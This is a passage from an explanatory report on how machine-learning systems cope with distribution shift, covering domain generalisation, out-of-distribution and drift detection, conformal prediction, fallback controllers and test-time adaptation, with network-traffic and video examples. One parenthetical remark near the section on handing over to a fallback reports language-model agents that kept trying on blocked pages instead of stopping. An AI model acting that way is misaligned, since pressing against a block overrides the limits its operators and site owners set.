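| Motor faults from vibration and sound | 69.9 | 78.2 | 99.9 |
| Mood of a speaker | 65.6 | 66.6 | 75.2 |

The eight-point gain on motor faults is substantial, although Dong and colleagues call the improvements marginal. The best method varied with the task. The method that scored highest on the kitchen task scored lowest on the motor task, slightly below ERM, so a user who has no labels from the new domain can't count on choosing the specialised method that scores best there.

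One method, MOOSA, nevertheless beat ERM's average accuracy in all ten main comparisons with several training domains, by 1.0 to 8.3 points. It also trains on auxiliary tasks, such as reconstructing one kind of signal from another. Although three of the benchmark's authors also developed MOOSA, these gains are better evidence for specialised training than anything in DomainBed's original results.

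The variety of the training data mattered at least as much. When the researchers trained on motors under a single operating condition, accuracy in the hardest transfer was between 2% and 18%, depending on the method. They suggest that much of the apparent progress may come from covering more domains. Removing the video from a model trained on video and sound lowered performance by 36.5 to 43.9 points, far more than the choice of method could recover. Hiding one signal at random during training, a simple form of augmentation, reduced this loss.

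### Did large pre-trained models change the verdict?

Most of the models in these comparisons had pre-trained on no more than a million images or a few hundred thousand videos. CLIP learned from hundreds of millions of captioned images and can label a new image by finding the caption that fits it best. Dong and colleagues tested CLIP and Qwen2.5-VL, a model that answers questions about images, on two of their tasks without further training. The table compares their results, in per cent, with those of the trained models.

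| Model | People, animals and cartoon figures | Unfamiliar kitchens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ERM | 68.9 | 59.8 |
| Best specialised method | 71.0 | 64.9 |
| CLIP, largest version | 91.1 | 33.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 3 billion parameters | 74.7 | 39.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion parameters | 87.0 | 35.7 |
| Trained on the test domain | 92.8 | 71.1 |

CLIP gained 22 points over ERM on the change from people to animals and cartoons, about ten times the gain of the best specialised method. It did much worse than ERM in the kitchens, where a camera on the cook's head records fine movements. A plausible explanation is that the web contains many captioned cartoons but probably few close-up pictures of hands with captions that distinguish one kitchen task from another. Both pre-trained models are old by current standards, and newer ones may do better in the kitchens.

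Pre-training on this scale works partly because the training data covers domains that would otherwise be unfamiliar to the model. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) found that the domains in standard benchmarks are not well separated for a model like CLIP. It argues that the benchmarks are too easy for large models, possibly because the pre-training data already included similar pictures or even the same ones. Such overlap is no problem for someone who wants to classify cartoons, but it makes a high score weak evidence of how the model would handle a domain that the web does not cover.

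Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, tested this more directly. Before any further training, they measured how closely the model's description of each test picture matched its description of the correct label:

alignment = cosine of the angle between the picture's vector and the label's vector

They then trained the model on other domains with existing methods. Its accuracy was then close to zero for some of the least aligned pictures and nearly perfect for the best aligned ones. Alignment predicted success much better than the presence of a similar picture in a large collection of web images did, so success depended on how well the model had learned such pictures. Every method did badly on poorly aligned pictures, where a recent leading method did slightly worse than a combination of older ones. Some methods even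 beat a model trained on the test domain when the pictures were well aligned.

Large pre-trained models have become the best starting point for tasks that web data cover well, and the choice among IRM, CORAL and their successors matters less for those tasks. This is not yet true of data with no comparable public record. Dong and colleagues point out that the models they tested do not accept vibration signals or raw audio. Pre-trained models exist for network traffic, but the five published ones did poorly at identifying websites from single packets once the test kept each connection's packets together.

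## Can a system recognise unfamiliar conditions and fall back safely?

Training prepares a model only for changes that its developers recorded, simulated or assumed. For other changes, a system can try to recognise that conditions are unfamiliar and hand the decision to a person or to a simpler, well-understood fallback procedure. Out-of-distribution detection checks whether a single input is unlike the training data, while drift detection checks whether the stream of inputs as a whole has changed. If machine-control traffic rises from 5% to half of the manufacturer's connections, the stream has changed substantially, but every record may still look like the training data. A single message in a protocol absent from the classifier's training data is unfamiliar, but it hardly moves the averages of a stream with millions of records.

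### Confidence, energy and distance

Many detectors of unfamiliar inputs work with a model that has already finished training. They give each input a familiarity score and reject it if the score falls below a threshold. The simplest score is the model's own confidence. A classifier computes a number z_k, called a logit, for each class k and turns these numbers into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

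A classifier's confidence is the largest of its class probabilities. These always add up to one, so the classifier cannot output "none of these" unless its developers have added such a class. Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* that deep networks always return a prediction, possibly a confident one, even for nonsensical inputs.

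A classifier's confidence can even rise as inputs get further from its training data. Suppose its logit for theft is the size of an upload in gigabytes minus one, its logit for a benign transfer is always zero, and no upload in training exceeded 3 gigabytes. The classifier is 88% confident of theft at 3 gigabytes and more than 99.9999% confident at 20. Neural networks are more complicated, but many are made of straight-line pieces and extrapolate in much the same way.

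The energy score keeps some information that the confidence loses:

log Σ_k exp(z_k)

Logits of 10 and 5 give the same confidence as logits of 2 and −3, about 99.3%, but the energy score is about 10 for the first pair and 2 for the second. Low logits for every class suggest that the input has few features of any of them. However, the energy score does not help with the large upload, which appears more familiar than the 3-gigabyte upload because it scores 19 rather than 2.1.

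Distance scores compare the network's internal description of an input, a list of numbers φ(x), with the descriptions of training examples. A common choice is the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class c,

(φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ C⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_c)

where μ_c is the average description of the class and the matrix C records how much the numbers vary and how they vary together. Suppose the description consists of a connection's packet count and byte count, scaled to have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. A connection two units above average on both has a distance of 4.2. One that is two units above average on packets and two below on bytes has a distance of 80, because many packets with few bytes is a rare combination.

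This formula assumes that every class forms a single cloud and that all the clouds have the same shape. Nearest-neighbour scores avoid this assumption by measuring the distance to training examples, but the system then has to store and search those examples. Yahiaoui and colleagues propose a compromise that divides each class's training examples into clusters, records the lowest and highest value of each internal number in each cluster, and counts how many of a new input's numbers fall outside these ranges.

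Any distance score depends on which features the network has kept. If an unfamiliar kind of traffic differs from familiar kinds only in a feature the network learned to ignore, the network's internal description of it will look ordinary. Early layers usually keep more of this detail than late ones. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection*, therefore join descriptions from several layers into one before measuring anything. Their method, PRISM, summarises the main patterns of variation in the training data with 512 numbers. It multiplies an input's Mahalanobis distance within those patterns by the size of the part the patterns cannot explain. In their tests, PRISM added less than 1% to the running time when the network processed at least 16 images at once.

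### How well detection works on near and far novelty

Krumpl and colleagues compared PRISM with 22 other methods on three groups of image collections. The table shows some of the results. Each score is the AUC × 100 for ranking familiar images above unfamiliar ones, and random guessing would score about 50.

| Score | Everyday images | Medical images | Industrial images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
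| Confidence | 81.5 | 57.8 | 73.1 |
| Energy | 70.1 | 55.1 | 67.3 |
| Nearest neighbours | 86.0 | 75.5 | 92.5 |
| Mahalanobis, one layer | 80.8 | 83.5 | 95.3 |
| Mahalanobis, several layers, tuned on unfamiliar examples | 74.8 | 98.4 | 93.8 |
| PRISM | 90.4 | 94.9 | 96.6 |

Confidence and energy did little better than guessing on the medical images. In one industrial task, on wheat, the energy score's AUC was 26, so it usually rated unfamiliar images as more familiar than familiar ones. The tuned method was the best on medical images but scored only 54 on ImageNet-1k, a set of photographs in a thousand classes. Its settings depended heavily on which unfamiliar examples the researchers used to choose them. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus*, a 2026 paper on detectors that need no training for the task, also argues in its subtitle that rankings of such detectors do not transfer. The PRISM figures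 come from its own developers, and none of the tests involved network traffic.

These averages also combine easy and hard cases. The survey *Towards Open World Detection* (2025) calls unseen classes that resemble the training classes "near" and data with very different content "far". The next table shows near and far results separately for a method that uses CLIP, the model trained on captioned web images, from *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026). The researchers set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of familiar images.

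| Familiar classes | Unfamiliar images | Kind | AUC × 100 | Unfamiliar images accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet-1k | NINCO (other objects) | Near | 84.2 | 60.9% |
| ImageNet-1k | Textures | Far | 96.7 | 18.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | Near | 84.2 | 60.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | Handwritten digits | Far | 99.97 | 0.01% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Near | 91.8 | 37.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Handwritten digits | Far | 100.0 | 0.00% |

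Telling handwritten digits from photographs is a solved problem, but in two of the three tests where the unfamiliar images resembled the training data, the detector accepted about 60% of them as familiar. A network operator should also expect unfamiliar traffic to resemble known traffic much of the time. For example, a new version of a conferencing program resembles the old one. Bouke and colleagues' intrusion detectors missed every flow from the two attack families left out of their training.

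The 95% threshold is a research convention, and at scale it rejects many familiar inputs. In a service with 10 million requests a day, nearly all of them familiar, a 5% false rejection rate means about 500,000 false rejections a day. If each took a person one minute to check, the service would need more than a thousand full-time reviewers. If 10,000 of the daily requests were unfamiliar and the detector performed as it did on NINCO, it would reject about 3,900 of them along with about 499,500 familiar ones, so fewer than one in a hundred rejected requests would be unfamiliar.

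A looser threshold reduces the workload but also catches fewer unfamiliar inputs. If the scores of familiar and unfamiliar inputs follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.842 implies that the detector catches about 41% of unfamiliar inputs at this threshold, close to the measured 39%. If it rejected only 0.1% of familiar inputs, or 10,000 a day, it would catch about 5% of unfamiliar ones.

### When detection cannot be learned

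Better scores may improve these figures, but any score has limits. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, studied an algorithm that trains only on familiar examples but, in use, receives an unknown fraction α of its inputs from an unfamiliar distribution. The algorithm chooses from a set H of rules, each of which either assigns an input to a familiar class or rejects it. They call detection learnable for a collection of situations if, as training examples accumulate, the algorithm's expected loss approaches the lowest that H allows, at a rate that holds for every situation in the collection.

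An algorithm can fail to separate familiar from unfamiliar data when the two overlap. Suppose half of familiar records are of type A and half of type B, while half of unfamiliar records are of type B and half of type C. The algorithm should accept A and reject C, but the right choice for B depends on α, the share of all records that are unfamiliar. Accepting B produces errors on α/2 of all records, and rejecting it produces errors on (1 − α)/2. If α is 10%, the error rate is 5% when the algorithm accepts B and 45% when it rejects B. If α is 90%, these rates are reversed. The training data are the same in both cases, so the algorithm has to treat B the same way in both and does badly in one of them, however much training data it has.

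Fang and colleagues prove several impossibility results, each with its own conditions.

| Situations that may arise | Conditions on the set of rules H | Is detection learnable? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any familiar distribution with any unfamiliar one | H draws the line between accepting and rejecting in at least two ways | No |
| At least one overlapping pair, with α unknown | The lowest possible loss in H is zero on the familiar data alone and zero on the unfamiliar data alone | No |
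| Every pair that does not overlap | Some rule in H rejects any given input, H has a finite VC dimension, and there is no finite limit on how many inputs a rule can accept | No |
| Every pair that does not overlap | H comes from a sufficiently large fully connected network, or from a confidence or energy score computed on one | Only if the number of possible inputs is finite |

The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that the rules can divide into accepted and rejected in every possible way. A finite VC dimension is normally enough for ordinary classification to be learnable, but not here, because any finite sample leaves gaps where familiar or unfamiliar data could appear. The result for networks also assumes that rejecting a familiar input is penalised at least as heavily as assigning it to the wrong familiar class.

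Every digital record has a finite number of possible values, so the last condition holds on any real computer, but this helps little in practice. Fang and colleagues show that when there is only one familiar class, H must contain almost every possible way of dividing the inputs. The number of possible inputs is enormous even for a short record.

Choosing a threshold is only part of the difficulty. In a later paper, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) prove similar results for AUC, which does not depend on a threshold or α. They conclude that nobody should expect one detection algorithm to work everywhere.

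The theorems do not rule out success when the possible situations are restricted. If unfamiliar inputs always lie more than some fixed distance τ from familiar ones, a detector can accept everything within τ of a training example. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and with enough examples it accepts nearly all familiar ones. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) prove this in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, although the number of examples needed may differ between familiar distributions. One number suffices for all of them if the familiar data also fit within a region of limited size. They also strengthen one of the negative results by showing that a lack of overlap between familiar and unfamiliar data is not enough, even with no restriction on H and no common limit on the number of examples.

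This agrees with the benchmarks, where detection is nearly perfect for data as far apart as digits and photographs. Near novelty may involve overlap, in which case Fang and colleagues' theorems suggest that detection may be unlearnable, though they describe the theory of near novelty as an open question. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical methods may succeed because real data and benchmarks have convenient properties, but an operator seldom knows whether the next change will have them. The night-time uploads that mean theft at the insurer and a backup at the manufacturer can be identical in every recorded feature, in which case they overlap completely.

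### Deciding whether the stream has changed

A stream of inputs provides more evidence than a single one. A two-sample test compares a reference window, such as last month's records, with a recent one and calculates how often a difference at least as large would arise by chance. For a single measurement such as packet size, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test uses the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. For records with many features, developers can train a classifier to tell the two windows apart and test it on held-out records. If it does reliably better than guessing, the stream has changed. Tamang and colleagues note that the field has not yet established best practices for detecting shifts in high-dimensional data.

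Window size determines what a test can detect. Suppose control traffic rises from 5% to 6% of records. With 1,000 records in each window, the difference is about equal to its standard error, so the test will usually miss it. With 100,000 records, the difference is about ten times the standard error, so the test will almost certainly detect it, though the change may be too small to matter. Large windows also take longer to fill. Frequent testing produces more false alarms. A test with a 1% false-alarm rate, repeated every minute, produces about 14 a day on an unchanged stream, and fifty such tests on different features produce about 720.

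Sequential detectors avoid fixed windows by accumulating evidence. A classic one, CUSUM, updates a running sum after every measurement x_t:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + x_t − k)

and raises an alarm when S_t exceeds a threshold h. Let x_t have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 while nothing has changed, and set k to 0.5. Ordinary fluctuations then tend to cancel out, while a lasting rise makes the sum grow. The table uses a standard approximation and assumes one independent, normally distributed measurement a minute.

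| Threshold h | Average time between false alarms | Average delay after a rise of one standard deviation | After a rise of half a standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 5.6 hours | 8 minutes | 27 minutes |
| 5 | 16 hours | 10 minutes | 38 minutes |
| 8 | 13 days | 16 minutes | 84 minutes |

Doubling the threshold from 4 to 8 makes false alarms over fifty times rarer but about doubles the delay in detecting the larger change. Real network measurements are often heavy-tailed, and a busy minute tends to follow another busy minute, so a threshold chosen from this table would produce more false alarms than the table shows.

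Because these detectors monitor only inputs, they can react to a harmless change and miss a harmful one, such as the manufacturer's ban on remote logins. Monitoring the error rate avoids both problems but requires labels. To distinguish an error rate of 1% from one of 3%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 10% risk of missing the change, analysts need about 370 randomly chosen labelled records. If they label 100 a day, this takes nearly four days.

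### Conformal prediction

A system can also show uncertainty by giving a range of answers that widens when it has been wrong too often. Conformal prediction turns any model's forecasts into such ranges. Suppose the developers of a video player compare 99 of its download time forecasts with the true times. They sort the errors by size, ignoring direction, and take the 90th smallest, say 0.8 seconds. If the next forecast is 2 seconds, the player reports a range from 1.2 to 2.8 seconds.

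If the new case comes from the same source as the 99 old ones, this range contains the true time with a probability of at least 90%, however poor the forecasts are. This is because the new case's error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in order of size, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. In general, for n old cases and a permitted miss rate α, the developers rank the old errors from smallest to largest and take the one in place (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. A poorer model needs wider ranges to meet the guarantee.

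The argument fails when the new case comes from a different distribution. *Not all distributional shifts are equal* (2024) reviews versions of the method adapted to covariate shift and label shift, and one that gives more weight to old cases resembling the new conditions. Each version requires some knowledge of how the data have changed.

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, introduced a version that needs no such knowledge but must learn the true outcome after every forecast. It adjusts the miss rate used for the next range:

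α(t+1) = α(t) + γ(α − err(t))

Here α is the target, γ is a step size, and err(t) is 1 if the range missed the outcome and 0 if it did not. With a target of 0.1 and a step size of 0.05, every hit raises the working rate by 0.005, which narrows the range slightly, and every miss lowers it by 0.045, which widens the range a lot. Suppose the connection deteriorates after the second forecast. With the same 99 old errors, the first seven steps might be:

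| Step | α(t) | Error used, by place among the 99 | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.100 | 90th | Hit |
| 2 | 0.105 | 90th | Hit |
| 3 | 0.110 | 89th | Miss |
| 4 | 0.065 | 94th | Miss |
| 5 | 0.020 | 98th | Hit |
| 6 | 0.025 | 98th | Miss |
| 7 | −0.020 | None: the range includes every possible time | Certain hit |

The long-run guarantee follows from adding up the steps. After T forecasts,

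average miss rate − α = (α(1) − α(T+1)) / (γT)

If the working rate falls below zero, the range includes everything, so the next forecast must be a hit, which raises the rate; if it goes above one, the range is empty, so the next forecast must be a miss, which lowers it. The working rate therefore stays between −γ and 1 + γ, and the difference on the right shrinks as T grows. With the numbers above, the miss rate is within 1.9 percentage points of 10% over 1,000 forecasts and within 0.19 points over 10,000, whatever happens to the network.

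*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls this a weaker guarantee because it applies only to average coverage over the stream. A procedure that gave an all-inclusive range 90% of the time and an empty one 10% of the time would satisfy it but be useless. A procedure that covered every office connection and missed every factory-floor connection would also satisfy it if the factory supplied a tenth of the traffic. In the example, the viewer experiences two unexpectedly slow downloads, at steps 3 and 4, before the range widens much. A larger γ makes the ranges adjust faster but also fluctuate more.

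The method needs true outcomes, which limits where it can be used. A video player can measure the download time within seconds, but the manufacturer's intrusion detector receives true outcomes only for connections that an analyst has investigated, often much later. The attacks it misses may therefore never be counted as errors.

### Handing over to a fallback

Once a system has a measure of doubt, it needs a rule for acting on it. The simplest is abstention, which means giving no answer and passing the case on. If a mistake costs 50 times as much as an analyst's check, the classifier should hand over any case in which its chance of error exceeds 2%. But the system has to estimate that chance, and the estimate is least reliable for unfamiliar inputs. Someone also has to be available to take the case. (The language-model agents that kept trying on blocked pages had the option of stopping and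 often failed to use it.)

A controller cannot decline to choose, because the next piece of video needs a quality setting and the next packet needs a sending rate. It has to hand over to another controller, and it has to do so quickly. Suppose a learned bitrate controller has 15 seconds of video in its buffer when the connection slows to 1 megabit a second. It keeps requesting 8-megabit chunks, which each hold four seconds of video but now take eight seconds to download. By the buffer equation, the next four downloads begin with 15, 11, 7 and 4 seconds in the buffer. If the monitor triggers after two slow chunks, a buffer-based fallback takes over with seven seconds of video left, requests 2-megabit chunks and avoids a stall. If the monitor waits for four slow chunks, the video has already frozen for a total of five seconds.

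A faster trigger produces more false alarms, and these have a cost too, because the learned controller is supposed to be better in familiar conditions. Let its advantage over the fallback be 1 unit in familiar conditions and its disadvantage d units in unfamiliar ones, which occur 1% of the time. Suppose the monitor recognises 70% of unfamiliar conditions and wrongly triggers in 5% of familiar ones. Compared with never switching, the system gains

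0.01 × 0.70 × d − 0.99 × 0.05 × 1

which is positive only if d is greater than about 7. A fallback therefore makes sense where failures are severe, as with a controller that leaves most of a link unused outside its training range. It is a poor bargain where the learned controller merely becomes a little worse.

Switching back is difficult because a score that hovers around a single threshold will move control back and forth. Each switch can cause a visible jump in picture quality or a new search for the right sending rate. Engineers usually reduce needless switching by using two thresholds, for example handing over to the fallback when the unfamiliarity score exceeds 0.8 and returning only after it has stayed below 0.5 for ten minutes. The gap and the waiting time also keep the weaker controller in use for longer after a false alarm.

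The fallback also changes the conditions that the monitor measures. When a cautious controller takes over, queues drain and delays return to normal, so the monitor registers a recovery. If the learned controller caused the queues, they build up again when it resumes control. The system can calculate what the learned controller would do without acting on it, but this does not show how the network would respond. A short trial on a few connections would show more, at some risk to their users.

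Handing over to a person takes longer than switching to an automatic fallback. An analyst can examine a suspicious connection in a minute, but nobody can choose a new sending rate every tenth of a second. People can approve a change of controller, set limits or shut a service down, but the automatic fallback has to keep the service running until they act.

AliCCS, Alibaba's congestion-control selector, keeps the server's default algorithm when it is unsure of the network type. Its randomised test therefore offers some evidence from real users about falling back, but the test measured the whole system and does not show how much the fallback contributed. AliCCS also needs no return rule of the kind described here, because its fallback leaves the default in place. Even a well-established default can fail in conditions its designers did not have in mind, as CUBIC did under mobile operators' speed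 caps.

### Radio networks facing unforeseen events

Falling back may matter most during a disaster that nobody has planned for. Matthiesen, Dekorsy and Popovski (2025) analysed this case in *Resilient Radio Access Networks* for the part of a mobile network that connects phones by radio. They consider rare, disruptive and unanticipated events that require very different actions from normal operation. The paper is theoretical and reports no experiments.

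Its first result concerns training. Most learning methods minimise an average loss, and the contribution of an event D to that average is

∫_D L dP

which shrinks to zero as the probability of D does. Suppose the ordinary loss is 1, and the loss in a disaster with a probability of one in a million is 1,000. The disaster adds only 0.001 to the average. Training would accept twice the damage in a disaster for a 0.2% improvement on ordinary days. Matthiesen and colleagues say that this will hardly surprise practitioners. Developers could give disasters more weight, but to choose the right weight they would need to know a probability that the paper considers practically impossible to calculate. They would also need examples, and an event that nobody has imagined is in neither the records nor the simulations.

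The second result is that a controller cannot reliably recognise a disaster from a single observation. A radio network observes much less than the full state of the world, so normal and disastrous states can produce the same observation. For example, the load on one mast might suddenly double because of a football match or the loss of a neighbouring mast. The controller can detect the disaster only through a shift in how often different observations occur, and this evidence takes time to accumulate. Many training methods make detection harder by treating examples as independent and so discarding their order in time.

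Matthiesen and colleagues conclude that a system based on statistical learning must keep learning during use. They cite work in which two widely used reinforcement-learning methods could not adapt to severe shifts, but one of them coped better after it detected the change and actively explored its new surroundings. However, exploring means trying actions with unknown results, so a network that tests an unreliable mode of operation during disaster relief could cut off communications.

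A fixed fallback avoids these experiments, but the analysis does not guarantee that it will suit the changed conditions. The paper instead suggests causal learning, which tries to identify relations that still hold after the change, so that fewer trials are needed. It acknowledges that suitably trained large language models might handle many such events, and that statistical learning theory does not fully explain how well these models cope with unfamiliar inputs. It still predicts that the most extreme events will require something beyond current machine learning, but this is a conjecture that has not been tested on a working network.

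## Can a deployed model adapt, and when must it be retrained?

How a deployed model can adapt depends on the information it receives during use. Unlabelled inputs are free and available immediately, and a system can use them alone to adjust parts of a neural network or correct for a change in how common each class is. A few labels from an analyst can show whether such a correction is right. A steady flow of outcomes, such as the download times that a video player records, lets developers retrain the whole model on current data.

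### Adapting to unlabelled inputs

Test-time adaptation updates a deployed model from the unlabelled inputs it receives. Its simplest form uses the batch normalisation layers found in many neural networks. Such a layer takes an internal number x and passes on

γ (x − μ) / σ + β

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of x in the training data, and γ and β are parameters learned in training. To adapt the model, the system replaces μ and σ with the mean and standard deviation of the current batch of inputs.

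Suppose x averages 50 in the insurer's traffic, with a standard deviation of 10, and averages 70 in attacks, which are rare. The average attack is then two standard deviations above the mean. If the manufacturer's routers add 20 to every value, ordinary traffic there averages 70 and looks like an attack. Re-estimating the mean as 70 solves the problem, because ordinary traffic is again centered on the mean and attacks, which now average 90, are again two standard deviations above it.

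But suppose the routers are the same and x has risen because attacks make up half of the current batch. The batch has a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of about 14, so the correction now places an attack only 0.7 standard deviations above the mean, which hides much of the evidence of the attack.

Small batches also make the batch mean less accurate. For n independent records, its typical error is σ/√n, which is an eighth of a standard deviation for 64 records and half of one for four. With a single record, the mean equals the record itself, so the layer outputs the same number whatever the record contains. The problem is smaller for images because each one supplies many values to the average, but *Temporal Test-Time Adaptation with State-Space Models* (2024) reports that some methods relying on these statistics did little better than random guessing on one image dataset at the smallest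 batch sizes.

Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, added a second step. After re-estimating μ and σ, Tent adjusts γ and β, which make up less than 1% of the model's parameters, to reduce the entropy of its predictions:

H = −Σ p_k log p_k

where p_k is the predicted probability of class k. A prediction of 60% to 40% has an entropy of 0.67, and one of 99% to 1% has an entropy of 0.06. Tent therefore makes the model more confident. The researchers chose this aim because confident predictions are more often correct, and because blur, noise and other corruptions of an image raise the entropy. The table shows the percentage of errors on two image collections at the severest level of corruption.

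| Images | No adaptation | New normalisation statistics | Tent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 40.8 | 17.3 | 14.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 67.2 | 42.6 | 37.3 |

Most of the improvement came from the normalisation statistics. Tent raised the error from 71.3% to 79.8% on one difficult change, from handwritten digits to photographed house numbers.

### How adaptation collapses to one class

Entropy reaches its minimum of zero when the model assigns every input to the same class with complete certainty. Wang and colleagues expected to prevent this by adjusting parameters that all inputs in a batch share. A small example shows how it can happen anyway. Let z be a detector's log-odds that a record is an attack, p the corresponding probability, and β a number that the detector adds to every z. One step of entropy minimisation with step size η is

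β ← β + η × average of z p (1 − p)

Each record pushes β towards the class the detector currently assigns to it. If a batch contains two records at z = 1 and two at z = −1, these pushes cancel. If it contains three at z = 1 and one at z = −1, β rises by about 0.1 in the first step when η is 1. After eight steps on the same four records, the detector classifies the record at z = −1 as an attack too, so all four records then push β in the same direction.

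Correlated streams produce many batches dominated by one class, for instance when a port scan makes up most of the traffic for ten minutes. *Adapt in the Wild* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) identifies small batches, classes that arrive unevenly and mixtures of shifts as common causes of failure. All three make batch normalisation's statistics unreliable. Mixtures of shifts do so because a single mean and standard deviation cannot fit several distributions.

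Networks that normalise each input separately avoid this problem and are more stable, but Tent could still make them collapse under severe corruption because a few unreliable inputs caused very large updates. Niu and colleagues developed SAR to prevent this. It excludes inputs whose predictions have high entropy, and favours parameters that can be changed slightly without much effect on prediction entropy. A later version, SAR², also penalises internal representations that favour particular classes.

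Unknown classes make collapse more likely. *Unified Entropy Optimization for Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation* (2024) explains that they distort the normalisation statistics, and that minimising entropy makes the model confident about inputs it should reject. This overconfidence also undermines any detector that uses the model's confidence to identify unfamiliar inputs. *Towards Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation Utilizing the Wisdom of Crowds in Entropy Minimization* (Lee, Das and colleagues, 2023) found that long adaptation on street scenes containing unfamiliar objects, such as guardrails, significantly worsened performance.

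The harm depends on the kind of unfamiliar input. The table, from *Reliable Neural Collapse Approximation for Open-World Test-Time Adaptation* (2026), shows percentage accuracy on the known classes of corrupted CIFAR-100 images when unfamiliar images are mixed in. OSTTA is a method designed for streams that contain unknown classes.

| Method | Random noise mixed in | House numbers mixed in | Other everyday objects mixed in |
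| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No adaptation | 25.3 | 26.3 | 25.8 |
| New normalisation statistics | 21.2 | 30.6 | 32.0 |
| Tent | 24.5 | 32.1 | 32.1 |
| OSTTA | 12.2 | 33.3 | 42.8 |

OSTTA was the best of these methods when house numbers or other everyday objects were mixed in, but by far the worst with random noise. An operator who does not know what kind of unfamiliar input will arrive cannot rely on this ranking.

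### Resetting the model

Early tests of adaptation were short, so they often missed slow collapse. *RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) introduced a benchmark of 7.5 million images whose corruptions gradually change, as when fog turns to rain. On its easiest level, accuracy was 34.1% without adaptation and 3.9% with Tent. All but one of the leading methods, including several with safeguards against collapse, eventually did worse than no adaptation. Re-estimating only the statistics for each batch remained better than no adaptation, because errors in one batch do not carry over to the next.

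The researchers' own method, RDumb, minimises entropy but restores the original parameters after every 1,000 batches. Its accuracy averaged 37.9% over five test sets, compared with 35.5% for the best of the more elaborate methods. This result cast serious doubt on the field's progress in 2023, and newer methods have only partly removed that doubt.

*When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (Lim, Hwang and Lee, 2026) proposes ASR, a method that resets the model when its predictions become concentrated on fewer classes than usual. ASR averages the model's outputs over a batch and compares the entropy of the result with a running average. It resets the layers nearest the output first, because corruption tends to start there. The table gives percentage accuracy on the three levels of the RDumb benchmark. ETA minimises entropy on selected inputs, and ROID, from 2024,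 also blends the adapted model with the original.

| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No adaptation | 33.9 | 16.9 | 1.3 |
| ETA | 43.2 | 19.0 | 0.3 |
| ETA with periodic resets | 49.5 | 39.4 | 9.8 |
| ETA with ASR | 51.2 | 41.9 | 17.1 |
| ROID | 49.9 | 40.5 | 12.5 |
| ROID with periodic resets | 49.7 | 40.1 | 15.4 |
| ROID with ASR | 51.4 | 42.8 | 22.2 |

Periodic resets rescued ETA but slightly worsened ROID on the easier levels. In another test on the hard level, where each corruption lasted for a random time, periodic resets lowered ROID's accuracy from 16.5% to 16.0%, while ASR raised it to 21.6%. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) also criticises periodic resets, because accuracy drops sharply after each one and no single interval is likely to suit every case. Still, it describes its own method's accuracy as comparable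 to RDumb's.

Collapse also still occurs. When Lim and colleagues tested REM, a method from 2025, with a different network, it reached 66.2% on the easy level, compared with 54.9% without adaptation. On the hard level it averaged 11.0%, below the unadapted model's 14.8%. All of these tests used images, so they are only indirect evidence about adapting a traffic classifier.

### Correcting for a changed share of attacks

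Predictions may become skewed because the model has collapsed or because the classes themselves have become skewed. Lim and colleagues point out that a system cannot distinguish these cases without true labels. ASR does not have to distinguish them, because a needless reset usually did little harm in their tests. However, an operator who wants to know how common attacks are does have to distinguish them.

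Under label shift, the detector's true-positive rate r and false-positive rate f stay the same. If attacks make up a share π of the traffic, the detector flags a share

q = πr + (1 − π)f

and solving for π gives

π = (q − f) / (r − f)

Suppose a detector catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 10% of benign connections. If it flags 18% of connections, the estimated attack share is (0.18 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10), or 10%. With several classes, the same reasoning gives one equation per class.

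The system can then correct its probabilities without retraining by multiplying the odds of an attack by

[π_new / (1 − π_new)] / [π_old / (1 − π_old)]

If the detector learned from equal numbers of attacks and benign records, but attacks now make up 10% of records, adjusting for the change multiplies its odds that a record is an attack by one-ninth. A record that it gave a 90% chance of being an attack, or odds of 9 to 1, now has a 50% chance.

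A weak detector makes the estimate of π unreliable. With 1,000 connections, the standard error is about 1.5 percentage points for the detector above. With rates of 55% and 45%, it would be about 16 points, because the formula would divide the sampling error by 0.1 instead of 0.8.

More data reduces this error but cannot verify the assumption behind the formula. Suppose new software at the manufacturer has raised the false-positive rate to 18% and there are no attacks at all. The detector again flags 18% of connections, and the formula again gives 10%. The flags alone cannot distinguish the two cases. Of 1,800 alarms in 10,000 connections, 900 are real in one case and none in the other. (Some failures are visible: if the detector flagged only 6%, the estimated share would be −5%, so at least one of the assumed rates would have to be wrong, apart from sampling error.)

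Labelling a few alarms can help show whether attacks have become more common or the false-positive rate has changed. If half of the alarms are real, the chance that ten random alarms are all false is about 1 in 1,000. Analysts who find ten false alarms should therefore re-estimate the false-positive rate instead of correcting for more attacks. Such a small sample can help them choose a correction or adjust a threshold, but it usually contains too few kinds of traffic to retrain a detector.

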